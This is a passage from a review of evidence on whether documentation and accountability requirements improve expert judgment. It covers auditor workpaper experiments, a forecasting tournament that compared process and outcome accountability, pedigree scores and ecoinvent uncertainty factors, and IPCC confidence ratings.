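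Rating jams and recognizing faces fit the intuitive side well enough, and weighing evidence about the Sabines fits the analytic side. Predicting basketball games is harder to classify, because listing reasons appears to have hurt the fans' predictions even though their main mistake seems to have been neglecting base rates, which an analytic forecaster would have started from. Researchers can use the distinction to predict when listing reasons will hurt only if they classify tasks in advance, rather than calling a task intuitive because reasons turned out to hurt it.

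Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) tested whether justifying judgments in writing affects their accuracy, in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. They asked people to rate the toxicity of imaginary bugs from 0 to 50, based on the size of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. For 144 people, toxicity depended on a formula that multiplied some of these features together. Most people can't work out such a formula and do better by remembering similar bugs. For another 110 people, toxicity was a simple weighted sum, which suits explicit reasoning. The researchers expected written justifications to reduce accuracy in the first group and improve it in the second.

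Everyone practiced by estimating the same 25 bugs ten times each, and learned the right answer after each of the 250 estimates. The justification groups also had to explain 20 of these estimates well enough for someone else to reproduce them, and could win a voucher if the explanation worked. Then everyone judged new bugs without feedback. With the multiplied features, the typical error was 6.2 for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for people who hadn't. With the weighted sum, it was 6.2 and 5.8. These differences could be due to chance. The results for the multiplied features were between five and six times more likely if the groups didn't differ than if they did. The results for the weighted sum were about eleven times more likely if justification had no effect than if it helped.

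People became slightly less confident just after writing a justification, but the effect didn't last into later trials. Better justifications weren't associated with better estimates. The tasks differed from McMackin and Slovic's, and people had to explain only one practice estimate in twelve or thirteen, so this isn't a failed replication. The constant feedback may also have taught people what they would otherwise have learned by explaining. But the results do mean that knowing whether a task is intuitive isn't enough to predict the effect of a documentation requirement.

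Hoffmann and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies favouring process accountability compared it with outcome accountability, and few compared it with no accountability. People judged on their process may have done better only because people judged on their outcomes did worse. An institution that can't observe outcomes can't use outcome accountability anyway, so it shouldn't assume that it will see the same advantage.

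### Judges and auditors

Judges have much more practice at explaining their decisions than students in a laboratory do. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018), the legal scholar John Zhuang Liu described an experiment with sitting judges in China, some of whom had to write reasons for their decisions. Liu reported that writing reasons reduced bias. Experiments on bias are useful when nobody knows the correct decision, because researchers can still measure how far an irrelevant fact sways people. But less bias doesn't guarantee a correct decision, since people can still misjudge the relevant facts.

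Auditors resemble risk assessors more closely. They rate the risk that a company's accounts contain errors or fraud, and record their evidence in documents called work papers, which a more senior auditor reviews. The ratings determine how much checking the audit team does.

Auditors can give these ratings in words or in numbers. M. David Piercey compared the two in a 2006 dissertation, *Somewhat Possible or Substantial Doubt?*, and returned to the subject in *Documentation requirements and quantified versus qualitative audit risk assessments* (2011). The dissertation found that verbal assessments were more biased than numerical ones but easier to justify, and that auditors used wording to reach the conclusion they preferred. It also suggested that documentation requirements have unintended effects when auditors assess risk in words. For example, an auditor who would like a client to pass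 might call a risk "somewhat possible" and find evidence to fit, because the phrase is compatible with almost anything. A figure of 30% is easier to challenge. Critics who worry about false precision often prefer words to numbers, but Piercey's findings suggest that using words can make assessments more biased.

A documentation requirement can also work by discouraging people from changing an existing number. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, cites work by Paul Goodwin in which people adjusting computer forecasts made fewer needless changes when they had to document their reasons. People who know of something the forecast missed, like Meehl's broken leg, can still report it, while people who merely feel like changing the number tend to leave it alone. This is an improvement if the existing number is good, as a statistical forecast based on plenty of past data often is. In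 many organisations, however, the existing number is just the one somebody wrote down the year before.

Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested that situation with 111 junior auditors from several firms. The auditors read about a client and rated 19 risks, with evidence for each rating. Fourteen of the risks had changed since the previous year and five hadn't. Some auditors received work papers with last year's ratings and evidence already in the spaces for this year's. Others started with blank papers, although they could look up last year's in a separate file. Half of each group also received guidance saying that the firm cared most about getting the direction of any change right, and explaining why. The average numbers of correct ratings were:

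| Work papers | Changed risks (out of 14) | Unchanged risks (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Pre-filled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the guidance, auditors with pre-filled papers noticed about half of the changes, while those with blank papers noticed 70%. This is good evidence of box-ticking, because everyone had the same information and the same duty to document. The result replicates a 2018 finding by Bonner, Majors and a third colleague.

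According to the table, pre-filled papers produced about 0.29 more correct ratings for each unchanged risk but about 0.17 fewer for each changed one. If those rates held for other mixtures of risks, pre-filled papers would produce more correct ratings whenever fewer than about 62% of the risks had changed. Real clients may often be that stable. But a count of correct ratings treats all errors alike, and missing a new danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm about an old one.

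The guidance removed most of the harm without making auditors with pre-filled papers change ratings that were still correct. In the 2018 study, reminders to be sceptical and not to rely on earlier audits had failed. Bonner and Majors think the new guidance worked because it showed auditors what to look for, made it less acceptable to keep last year's rating when in doubt, and meant they didn't have to agonise over the exact number. However, the evidence that it helped more with pre-filled papers than with blank ones is borderline and so far comes from one experiment.

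More thorough documentation can also mislead the person writing it. In *The Effect of Fraud Assessment Documentation Structure on Auditors’ Ability*, Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis gave 54 auditors a case based on a real company that had suffered a fraud, with 126 items of evidence. One group documented the evidence that supported its assessment of the company's controls, another documented important evidence on both sides, and a third documented important evidence on both sides for each component of the controls separately. The auditors then rated four serious weaknesses on a ten-point scale, where 1 meant "highly likely to be a problem area". The groups averaged 3.89, 3.94 and 5.61, so the auditors with the most detailed format were the least worried. Their ratings were also furthest from those of three audit partners who served as experts.

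This happened even though they recorded more negative items than either of the other groups, about 18 each against about 13. But they also recorded 33 positive items, against 8 and 15. Agoglia and colleagues argue that each item counts for less when there are more of them, so the long list of things the company did well diluted the warnings. Something similar could happen in a risk assessment that documents fifty working safeguards alongside one that doesn't work.

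A second set of 54 auditors, mostly managers, then reviewed these files and gave their own ratings. The difference between the formats shrank and was no longer statistically significant, and the more experienced reviewers corrected the most. Among reviewers of the detailed files, those with more experience of this kind of review gave an average rating of 3.79, compared with 5.03 from those with less. The reviewers had the original case as well as the file, which probably helped. A reader who sees only the evidence record is less likely to notice that good news takes up too much of it.

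### From one session to a standing rule

None of these experiments asked people for the probability of a rare event and then checked whether it happened. Koriat's questions come closest in form, since they asked for probabilities. In typical studies, when people are 90% sure of one of two answers, the other is right about 25% of the time, rather than the 10% they imply. People therefore underrate the answer they think unlikely, and giving reasons against their preferred answer corrects for this. By the same logic, someone who gives a catastrophe a 1% chance might raise the figure after writing down how it could happen, and someone who gives it 99% might lower theirs after writing down how it might not. But quiz questions usually offer two plausible answers, while many imaginable disasters have almost no chance of happening, and writing a vivid scenario for one of those could push a sensible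 estimate too high.

Low probabilities are also hard to check in a laboratory. If researchers collected forecasts of 100 unrelated events, each with a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 37% chance that none happened. A forecaster who had said 0.1% every time would then look better than one who had correctly said 1%.

The basketball study compared picks with real outcomes, but its games were frequent and often close, and it counted correct picks without asking for probabilities. The audit experiments are probably the most similar to institutional risk assessment, because their participants were professionals who read a file, rated dangers that seldom materialise and expected someone to review their work. However, the researchers or senior auditors determined the correct answers. The detailed format that made auditors less worried also moved their judgments further from expert opinion,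 but if the danger were new, one would want to test expert opinion itself.

A standing rule would last longer than any of these experiments. People in an experiment explain themselves for an hour or so, usually to a stranger who has no power over them. Under a permanent rule, experts would learn what reviewers accept. Practice might make them better at finding reasons against their own views, or only better at writing reasons that nobody objects to. Bonner and Majors imitate one effect of time by giving auditors the previous year's answers, but they don't follow the same auditors from year to year.

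Experts under a real rule can also decline to give an estimate, so these experiments are nearly useless for predicting who would stop publishing. Everyone in the audit experiments with pre-filled papers and in the experiment with three formats had to document something, so those experiments are more useful for designing a requirement than for deciding whether to have one. Forecasting tournaments, such as those behind *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), let researchers study thousands of written explanations of forecasts about real events, although this research mostly compares good explanations with poor ones.

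## A forecasting tournament that scored explanations

One large tournament varied how much explanations counted, then checked the forecasts against real events. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three groups. They judged the process group on how it made its forecasts, the outcome group on accuracy, and the hybrid group on both.

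The experiment ran from August 2014 to June 2015, as part of a competition sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It had 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before January and whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities, could add written explanations, and could revise both until the question closed. They came from professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and 94% had completed four years of higher education. About a third worked alone and the rest in teams of about 13.

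### How the scoring worked

Everyone first took a 90-minute online course in ten guidelines, which the researchers called CHAMPS KNOW after their initials:

| Guideline | What it asks of the forecaster |
|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Find similar past events and work out how often they happened |
| Hunt for information | Search for relevant evidence |
| Adjust | Update the forecast for news and the passage of time |
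| Models | Look for mathematical and statistical models |
| Post-mortems | Review past forecasts, both good and bad |
| Select effort | Work hardest where the work is likeliest to pay off |
| Know the power players | Study the goals, abilities and limits of political leaders |
| Norms and protocols | Check the rules of the institutions involved |
| Other perspectives | Consider pressure from below, such as populist movements |
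| Wildcards | Allow for surprises |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports randomised tests of the training over four seasons. Successive versions improved people's accuracy scores by 6% to 11%, although the training took less than an hour.

After the course, the researchers told the outcome group to forecast as accurately as possible, using any method. They told the process group that its score would depend on the quality of its forecasting process and that bad luck wouldn't lower it. The hybrid group's score gave equal weight to accuracy and process.

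The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from automatic counts of four things: forecasts per question, hyperlinks per explanation, clicks on news stories, and "key comments", explanations that forecasters had marked as especially useful. Forecasters in teams had a few extra counts, such as the length of their forum posts. The researchers chose the counts that had best predicted accuracy in the previous three seasons. Forecasters learned roughly how the scoring worked but not which things were counted, so they had no particular reason to stuff their explanations with links.

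The other half came from trained forecasters who weren't competing with the authors. They rated the key comments from one to five for how useful they were and how insightfully they applied the guidelines. About eleven people rated each comment, without seeing the author's name or probability, and the researchers corrected for harsh and lenient raters. The researchers also threw out comments that contained only text from a drop-down menu. These were box-ticking, but one forecaster produced about 60% of them.

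### Accuracy

To compare the groups, Chang and colleagues averaged each group's forecasts on every day of every question and calculated the Brier score of the average. They used the doubled version of the score, on which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives 0.5. The table also shows how often reading an explanation led someone to revise a forecast, and how many forecasters stayed in the tournament:

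| Group | Brier score of pooled forecasts | Readings that led to a revision | Retention, working alone | Retention, in teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% | 78% | 81% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% | 82% | 80% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% | 86% | 85% |

The process group did significantly worse than both of the others. Someone who assigned a probability of 63% to the right answer on every yes-or-no question would score about 0.277, and someone who assigned 59% would score about 0.330. So the difference matters, but the process group still had a grasp of world politics.

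The difference was smaller for individual forecasters. The process group's disadvantage was barely significant on the Brier score and not significant when the researchers measured error by simple distance from the truth. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues had predicted something like this, because standard practices protect people from common mistakes at first but may then discourage them from experimenting.

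Feedback could also explain part of the outcome group's lead. Its members received an accuracy score and a ranking whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Members of the process group could see how events turned out, but their regular scores were monthly and rated their process. They got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the season. An institution that estimates the risk of unprecedented disasters can't offer the kind of feedback the outcome group received.

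The process group may also have received conflicting information about how they would be judged. The experiment's supplement, *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, reproduces a feedback letter to process forecasters. It begins with a statement that the researchers will judge them on the accuracy of their forecasts, followed by several paragraphs about the process score. The statement about accuracy may be only a copying error. If the real letters contained it, some of the process group may also have been aiming for accuracy, and the true difference between the two kinds of accountability could be larger than the one in the table.

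### The group with no accountability

Another set of forecasters, who weren't accountable for anything, had a pooled score of 0.411, much worse than even the process group's 0.330. This is weak evidence that accountability improved accuracy, because the unaccountable forecasters used a separate platform, had joined after seeing media coverage of the tournament, faced fewer entry requirements, and received neither the training nor any feedback.

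A fairer comparison is with people on the same platform who were judged on outcomes and scored 0.282, though Chang and colleagues warn that the two groups weren't well matched. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters in the main experiment scored 0.269 without training and 0.277 with it. But accountability and feedback came together, so either could have produced the improvement. More importantly for documentation requirements, nobody on the separate platform was accountable for explanations, so the 0.411 score can't show what happens when an institution starts asking for them.

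### Signs of box-ticking

When forecasters submitted a prediction, the researchers asked them to tick which of the ten guidelines they had used. They ticked 1.6 on average. Forecasters who reported using more guidelines were more accurate, and the relationship was about equally strong in all three groups. Chang and colleagues had reasoned that the number of ticks would be unrelated to accuracy if people were ticking boxes as a ritual.

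This is decent evidence that the ticks were informative. It's weaker evidence that documentation requirements don't cause box-ticking, because the ticks didn't count toward the process score and the raters couldn't see them. A rule that rewarded ticks would give people more reason to add false ones. Careful people might also tick more boxes and forecast better without either causing the other.

The relationship was also small. Each additional guideline reported per forecast was associated with an improvement of 0.04 on a rescaled measure of error. Process forecasters did 0.10 worse on the same measure than outcome forecasters who reported using as many guidelines. Even if each reported guideline had caused the full 0.04 improvement, a process forecaster would have needed two and a half more per forecast to catch up.

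In data on single forecasts from the same season, however, Chang, Chen and colleagues found that trained forecasters' average error was higher when they ticked at least one guideline (0.42) than when they ticked none (0.37). Both results can be true, because better forecasters may tick more boxes overall, while people may tick the most boxes on questions they find hard.

Average error also differed a lot between guidelines. It was 0.17 for forecasts that used comparison classes and 1.04 for those that used post-mortems, presumably because people write post-mortems after getting something wrong. A reviewer who only counted guidelines would treat the two alike. If using comparison classes reduces error, which nobody has shown, a form with only the question "How often has this sort of thing happened before?" might do more good than one with ten sections.

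### What readers gained

The supplement gives an example of how an explanation could help another forecaster, using the question of whether any country would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria. One forecaster puts the chance at 15% and explains that a no-fly zone would need either the Syrian government's cooperation or the destruction of its air defences, would cost the US about $1 billion a month, and has no UN mandate. A second forecaster, who had said 30%, reads this, rates it "very useful" and moves to 15%. No country made the announcement, so the change improves her Brier score on the doubled scale from 0.18 to 0.045.

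Explanations from process forecasters led readers to revise their forecasts more often, about 106 times per thousand readings, compared with 82 for the outcome group. Across all the groups, 85% of revisions made the reader more accurate. At that rate, a thousand readings of the process group's explanations would produce about 90 improvements and 16 mistakes, compared with about 70 and 12 for the outcome group's. The typical improvement was about the same size for both.

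The 85% probably overstates somewhat how much the explanations contributed. Readers had already made a forecast on the question, perhaps weeks earlier, and returning to it let them account for newer events. To measure how much the explanations added, an experiment would need to have some readers revisit their forecasts without one. But newer events don't obviously explain why readers revised more often after reading the process group's work.

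Readers also rated the process group's explanations as more useful than the outcome group's, by 0.17 points on the five-point scale. The hybrid group's advantage over the outcome group was 0.14 points. When the researchers adjusted for length and the number of guidelines used, these advantages shrank to 0.01 and 0.05. So people scored on process wrote longer explanations that used more guidelines, and raters found such explanations more useful.

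The longer explanations may have contained more facts, as the one about Syria did, rather than padding. More accurate forecasters tended to write explanations that were rated more useful, but the correlation was 0.27, so differences in the ratings could account for only about 7% of the variation in accuracy. An institution that ranked its experts by how good their explanations looked would do better than chance but still get many of them in the wrong order. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, which reanalysed these ratings, gives another reason not to put much weight on length. The explanations that tournament readers rated were substantially longer than those in its main sample, but the forecasts that came with them were almost equally accurate.

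The tournament measured how much explanations helped individual readers, but explanations may have a further benefit for a reader who wants to combine many forecasts. *Tell Me Why* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats them as a way to learn how much forecasters' information overlaps, which helps to avoid counting the same information twice. The tournament's simple averages did not use explanations this way, so they may understate the value of explanations to an institution that reads them.

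### Who stayed

Among forecasters who worked alone, 86% of the outcome group stayed in the tournament, compared with 78% of the process group. In teams, the difference was four percentage points. Overall, about 85% of the outcome group stayed, compared with 81% of the hybrid group and 80% of the process group. Judging forecasters on process therefore seems to have led about one in twenty to leave.

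The retention figures are a rare measurement of the first step in a selection effect, which is people leaving. They don't show whether those who left were better forecasters than those who stayed, or held different views, so it's hard to tell how their leaving affected the estimates. The forecasters were also volunteers who could quit with almost no consequences. An expert whose job includes making risk estimates might put up with more paperwork, while a famous scientist doing an institution a favour might put up with less.

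### The closest test of a requirement

The process and outcome groups could both write explanations, but they earned credit for different things. Comparing them is therefore a poor way to estimate the effect of a documentation requirement, which normally adds an obligation without telling experts to stop caring about accuracy. Comparing the hybrid and outcome groups is better, because both received accuracy scores and only the hybrid group also had to care about how its process looked.

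The hybrid group's pooled Brier score was about 7% worse than the outcome group's, and the gap widened as questions approached their deadlines. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports no significant difference between the two groups in individual results, early or late in the season. Readers revised their forecasts about 21% more often after reading the hybrid group's explanations. Adding a process score therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, led a few forecasters to drop out, and made the explanations more persuasive. That looks like a reasonable trade for an institution whose estimates other people have to use.

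Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing explanations. Accuracy counted for only half of the hybrid group's score, so the researchers weakened the incentive to be accurate when they added one for process. The process score also rewarded frequent updating and reading the news, which have little to do with writing things down. And the outcome group wrote explanations too, so no group gave only numbers. Hoffmann and colleagues did compare required justifications with none and found no difference in accuracy, but their participants were judging imaginary bugs.

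Chang and colleagues point out that they had only one chance to design each kind of accountability, and that critics could always blame the process group's results on a badly designed score. They also think the setting favoured learning from outcomes because it had over 130 questions, clear answers and quick feedback. They consider the findings most relevant to forecasts one to two years ahead.

### Later evidence

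Most experiments comparing process and outcome accountability have favoured process accountability, so the tournament's result is unusual. Sluga's 2021 dissertation, *Hour of Judgment*, reviewed this literature and found that independent replications were "virtually nonexistent". It also includes a replication of a laboratory study by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), which found that process accountability improved judgments in simple tasks but not in complex ones. Sluga repeated a simple task, in which people learned to predict a product's popularity from features such as its colour and shape. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large and the statistical evidence was much less clear.

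These results are consistent with the tournament's. People in a short laboratory task have little time to learn from their mistakes, and in the tournament, too, the outcome group's advantage over individual process forecasters appeared only on later questions. Sluga also notes an exception to the usual laboratory result. Outcome accountability does better when process accountability holds people to a specific method that doesn't suit the task. An institution that prescribes one template for every kind of risk is likely to impose an unsuitable method on some of them.

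Other findings by Chang, the tournament's lead researcher, are harder to reconcile with its results. In *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation on a series of accountability studies, Chang reported that holding people accountable generally didn't improve their performance on politically charged tasks or those in which chance plays a large part, and sometimes made it worse. Certain types of accountability did help in some contexts. The dissertation gives world politics as an example of a field full of chance, which is another reason to be wary of the large gap between the tournament's accountable and unaccountable forecasters.

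## Tests of pedigree scores and confidence ratings

Pedigree scores and confidence ratings grade the evidence behind a number or a finding, whereas raters in the tournament judged whether an explanation was useful. Institutions publish the grade alongside the result, so readers who never open the evidence record still get some idea of what is in it. The grade helps these readers only if poorly graded numbers are usually less accurate. In most fields that is very hard to check, but one researcher has tried, using data on industrial emissions.

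### NUSAP and the pedigree matrix

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science, introduced pedigree scores because they thought policymakers were getting numbers with no indication of their quality. In a 1990 book, *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, they proposed writing such numbers in five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (NUSAP). If an inspector estimates that a factory leaks 40 tonnes of solvent a year, give or take half, the numeral is 40, the unit is tonnes per year and the spread is plus or minus 50%. The assessment is a judgment of how far to trust that spread, such as "90% confident" or "probably optimistic". The pedigree is a row of scores for how the inspector arrived at the figure.

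People assign the scores with a pedigree matrix, a table that describes what each score means on each criterion. Funtowicz and Ravetz's matrix for research results runs from 0 to 4:

| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Consensus among colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theory-based model | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
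| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guess | Low | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guess | None | No opinion |

If the inspector ran a computational model on educated guesses, and the result has high acceptance in a field with competing schools, the pedigree is (2, 1, 3, 2). Some analysts then add up the scores and divide by the maximum, which here gives 8/16, or 0.5.

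Analysts can change the criteria and the scale to suit the subject. Ciroth (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, mentions applications with 4, 7 and 39 criteria.

### From scores to a spread

Life-cycle assessment adds up a product's effects on the environment, from raw materials to disposal. It requires thousands of figures, such as the electricity used to make a kilogram of plastic. Many analysts take them from ecoinvent, a Swiss database. Often the database has only one source for a figure, and that source gives no range, so its managers work out a range from pedigree scores. They use a matrix adapted from one that Bo Weidema and Marianne Wesnæs designed in 1996. In this matrix 1 is the best score and 5 the worst, whereas higher scores are better in Funtowicz and Ravetz's.

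Suppose the database needs the electricity used to make a kilogram of some product, and the only available figure is 10 kilowatt-hours. An industry expert estimated it eight years ago for a single factory, in a region with similar production conditions but a different technology. Each score has a fixed variance, which is the uncertainty it adds:

| Criterion | This figure | Score | Variance added |
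|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Expert's estimate | 4 | 0.008 |
| Completeness | One site | 4 | 0.002 |
| Time | Eight years old | 3 | 0.002 |
| Geography | Similar conditions | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Technology | Same process, different technology | 3 | 0.008 |

Even a perfect figure has some uncertainty, because factories differ. ecoinvent calls this the basic uncertainty and sets its variance at 0.0006 for electricity. The total is a simple sum:

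σ² = σ²(basic) + σ²(reliability) + σ²(completeness) + σ²(time) + σ²(geography) + σ²(technology)

Here the variance comes to 0.0207, so σ is about 0.144. This is the variance of the figure's logarithm, because the method assumes that errors multiply, with the true value as likely to be double the estimate as half of it. Dividing and multiplying the figure by e^(2σ), which is 1.33, gives a 95% range of 7.5 to 13.3 kilowatt-hours. With top scores on every criterion, the range would have been 9.5 to 10.5.

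The result is easy to use, and computers can carry it through a calculation with thousands of inputs. But a figure with the worst score on everything would be an unqualified guess, of unknown age, from an unknown place, about a related process in a laboratory, and the formula gives it a 95% range of 4 to 25 kilowatt-hours. That range seems too narrow, because such a guess would have to be within a factor of 2.5 of the truth 19 times out of 20.

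The variances came from expert judgment, as ecoinvent's guidelines explain, and so did the basic uncertainties for different kinds of flow. The scheme therefore depends on the kind of estimate it marks down, which would score 4 for reliability at best.

### Testing the factors

Ciroth tried to replace these judgments with evidence. For each criterion, he sorted the entries in a database into groups that matched the scores. For the time criterion, for example, he started with recent vehicle emissions data and then added progressively older data. He divided the variation in each group by the variation in the best-scoring group to get the factor for each score. If the group with a score of 4 varied 1.2 times as much as the group with a score of 1, the factor for a score of 4 was 1.2.

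The measure of variation was the geometric standard deviation. When it is 1.2, about two-thirds of values usually lie within a factor of 1.2 of the middle one. Converted to that measure, the old and new factors compare as follows:

| Criterion | Old, score 3 | New, score 3 | Old, score 4 | New, score 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.05 | 1.61 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| Completeness | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
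| Time | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.19 |
| Geography | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.11 |
| Technology | 1.09 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 2.08 |

Ciroth considered the two sets of factors fairly similar, apart from technology and one of the reliability scores. They look more alike in his report than they are because the earlier table lists squared values. With the new factors, the 95% range for the electricity figure widens to 2.3 to 44 kilowatt-hours, and nearly all of the increase comes from reliability and technology. If the new factors are roughly right, the experts had made the ranges much too narrow.

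There are also good reasons to doubt the new factors, especially those for reliability. For a score of 3, a German database gave a factor of 1.61, while a European register of industrial pollution gave 1.02. Ciroth recommended the higher factor as a precaution. For a score of 5, the German data gave a factor of 44, which he dropped as probably too high, a decision he described as expert judgment.

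In the pollution register, emissions that companies had measured varied more than emissions they had estimated. Ciroth explains that measurements reflect real differences between plants, while people tend to estimate in similar ways. Someone guessing a transport distance, for example, will put 50 or 75 kilometres, not 48 or 79. The ratio for estimated data was therefore below 1, which would have meant that estimating a figure made it more certain. Ciroth inverted any such ratio, so about 0.73 became 1.37.

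Inverting the ratio gives a more sensible-looking factor but hides the main problem, which is that the method measures how much values differ from one another rather than how far they are from the truth. If everyone uses the same bad rule of thumb, their estimates will agree closely and all be wrong. Ciroth recognises that measuring reliability properly would require someone to both measure and estimate the same quantities.

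Taking ratios also makes the new factors too small. Suppose the best data have a geometric standard deviation of 2 and worse data have one of 3. The ratio is 1.5, but the database's formula adds squared logarithms, so combining 2 and 1.5 gives 2.2 instead of 3. Choosing the higher of two conflicting estimates, however, may make the factors too large, and it isn't obvious which error is larger.

Some of the data were also limited. The completeness factors come from weighing yoghurt cups in Berlin supermarkets, and the technology factors come mostly from data on cars. In *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013) present the factors as a first analysis that later work may change, and confirm that the earlier factors had no documented empirical foundation. The database's 2013 guidelines state that its factors for reliability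 and technology might be too low but keep them for the time being.

The scores have done better in tests than the factors. In *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory* (Weidema 1998), seven people scored the same ten datasets. They agreed on most scores and usually differed by one point when they disagreed. Fewer than 10% of the scores differed enough to affect the overall assessment of a dataset. Scoring took less than ten minutes per dataset.

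However, Weidema was testing his own matrix, and several of its criteria, such as the age of a figure, are close to matters of fact and easy to agree on. People may find it harder to agree whether a dissenting scientist is a rebel or a crank, which is the difference between a 3 and a 4 on Funtowicz and Ravetz's scale.

### The IPCC's confidence ratings

Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) report authors grade whole findings. Under guidance from 2010, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate scientific agreement as low, medium or high. They can then combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement clearly belongs at the top of the scale, and limited evidence with low agreement belongs at the bottom, but authors must decide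 for themselves where to place some of the combinations in between.

Probability has a separate scale, and authors following the guidance should not interpret confidence as a probability. On the probability scale, "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. US intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for 5% to 20%, so an official who reads both kinds of report has to keep track of which scale applies.

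Many authors find this hard to apply. For *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) interviewed 14 people, mostly authors, who had worked on two IPCC reports published in 2019. Most converted evidence and agreement directly into confidence. Two thought confidence meant something more, and one of them explained that an evidence rating only comments on the literature, whereas an author who expresses confidence is "owning" the assessment. Most distinguished confidence from probability, but one said that "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust.

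The interviews also contain some of the clearest descriptions of box-ticking in this literature. Some teams wrote their sections without ratings and added them once they knew which findings would go into the summary. One author's supervisor had strongly encouraged ending every section with a sentence that contained a rating. Other authors blamed sloppy ratings on deadlines, since most do IPCC work in their evenings and weekends. Adding a rating afterwards can't prompt much thinking if the conclusion is already written, but it isn't always wrong, because the author may have weighed the evidence while writing.

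Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed a larger group of IPCC experts. The experts rated their confidence given various combinations of evidence and agreement. Their ratings were higher when either was stronger, as the guidance intends, and they gave slightly more weight to evidence. The ratings were therefore far from random, but the experts were told the levels of evidence and agreement. In a real report they would first have to decide whether a set of studies counts as "medium", and they could disagree about that too.

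The experts were much less consistent about what the finished phrases meant. Kause and colleagues asked for the range of probabilities that each of four phrases conveyed, and counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range:

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
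| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since an expert who took "likely" to mean 60% to 90% would fail it. The IPCC also advises authors to give probabilities mainly when their confidence is high, so the phrases with medium confidence are unusual. Even so, experts who contributed to IPCC reports moved their ranges towards 50% when they saw "medium confidence", so they were treating confidence as part of the probability, contrary to the guidance. Their reading may well be the more sensible one, since someone who has doubts about a model's estimate of 95% should probably believe something lower.

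Policymakers and journalists are unlikely to do better. Kause and colleagues review studies in which members of the public disagreed widely about what the IPCC's probability words meant and interpreted them in line with their existing beliefs. Printing the numerical range next to the word makes interpretations more consistent. One IPCC author told Kause and colleagues that opponents often use the uncertainty statements to dismiss a report's findings altogether.

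### Which findings reach the summary

An IPCC report can run to many hundreds of pages, and most policymakers read only the summary. In a 2017 paper, Katharine Mach and colleagues counted the uncertainty terms in two successive rounds of the IPCC's major reports. They found that the later summaries contained more of these terms, a larger share of them confidence ratings, and fewer statements of low certainty.

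Janzwood extended the count to the chapters and summaries of three special reports from 2018 and 2019. The summaries of the two 2019 reports averaged about 11 uncertainty terms a page, compared with 4.3 in the major reports of 2007. In the summary of a report on the oceans and ice, 98.5% of these terms were confidence ratings. Separate ratings of evidence and agreement had almost disappeared, so readers couldn't tell whether scientists had few studies or many conflicting ones.

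Low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments, which must approve the summaries, would object to weak findings. One author imagined governments saying, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know."

Leaving low-confidence findings out of summaries selects among findings instead of experts, and it makes the body of knowledge look more certain to policymakers than it does to the authors. This can be a reasonable way to use a few pages, and the chapters remain public. But a low rating describes only the evidence, and a poorly understood process that might flood a city may matter more to a government than a well-understood one that won't. The IPCC's guidance allows for this by reserving low-confidence findings for areas of major concern, and authors said they could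 get one into a summary if they fought for it.

### Problems with scoring evidence

When analysts average pedigree scores, they treat a ranking as a measurement. A 4 for data is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good. Suppose one estimate scores 4 and 1 on two criteria and another scores 2 on both. The first has the higher average, 2.5 against 2. But the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 only rank the descriptions in the matrix, and 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10 would rank them in the same order. With those numbers, the second estimate has the higher average, 8 against 5.5.

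ecoinvent avoids this mistake, because it gives each score its own variance and doesn't assume that the steps are equal. Going from 1 to 2 on technology adds 0.0006, while going from 4 to 5 adds 0.08. The price is that someone has to supply 25 numbers, and the evidence for them is weak. Averaging avoids the work but not the choice, since an equal weight for every criterion is still a weight that nobody has tested.

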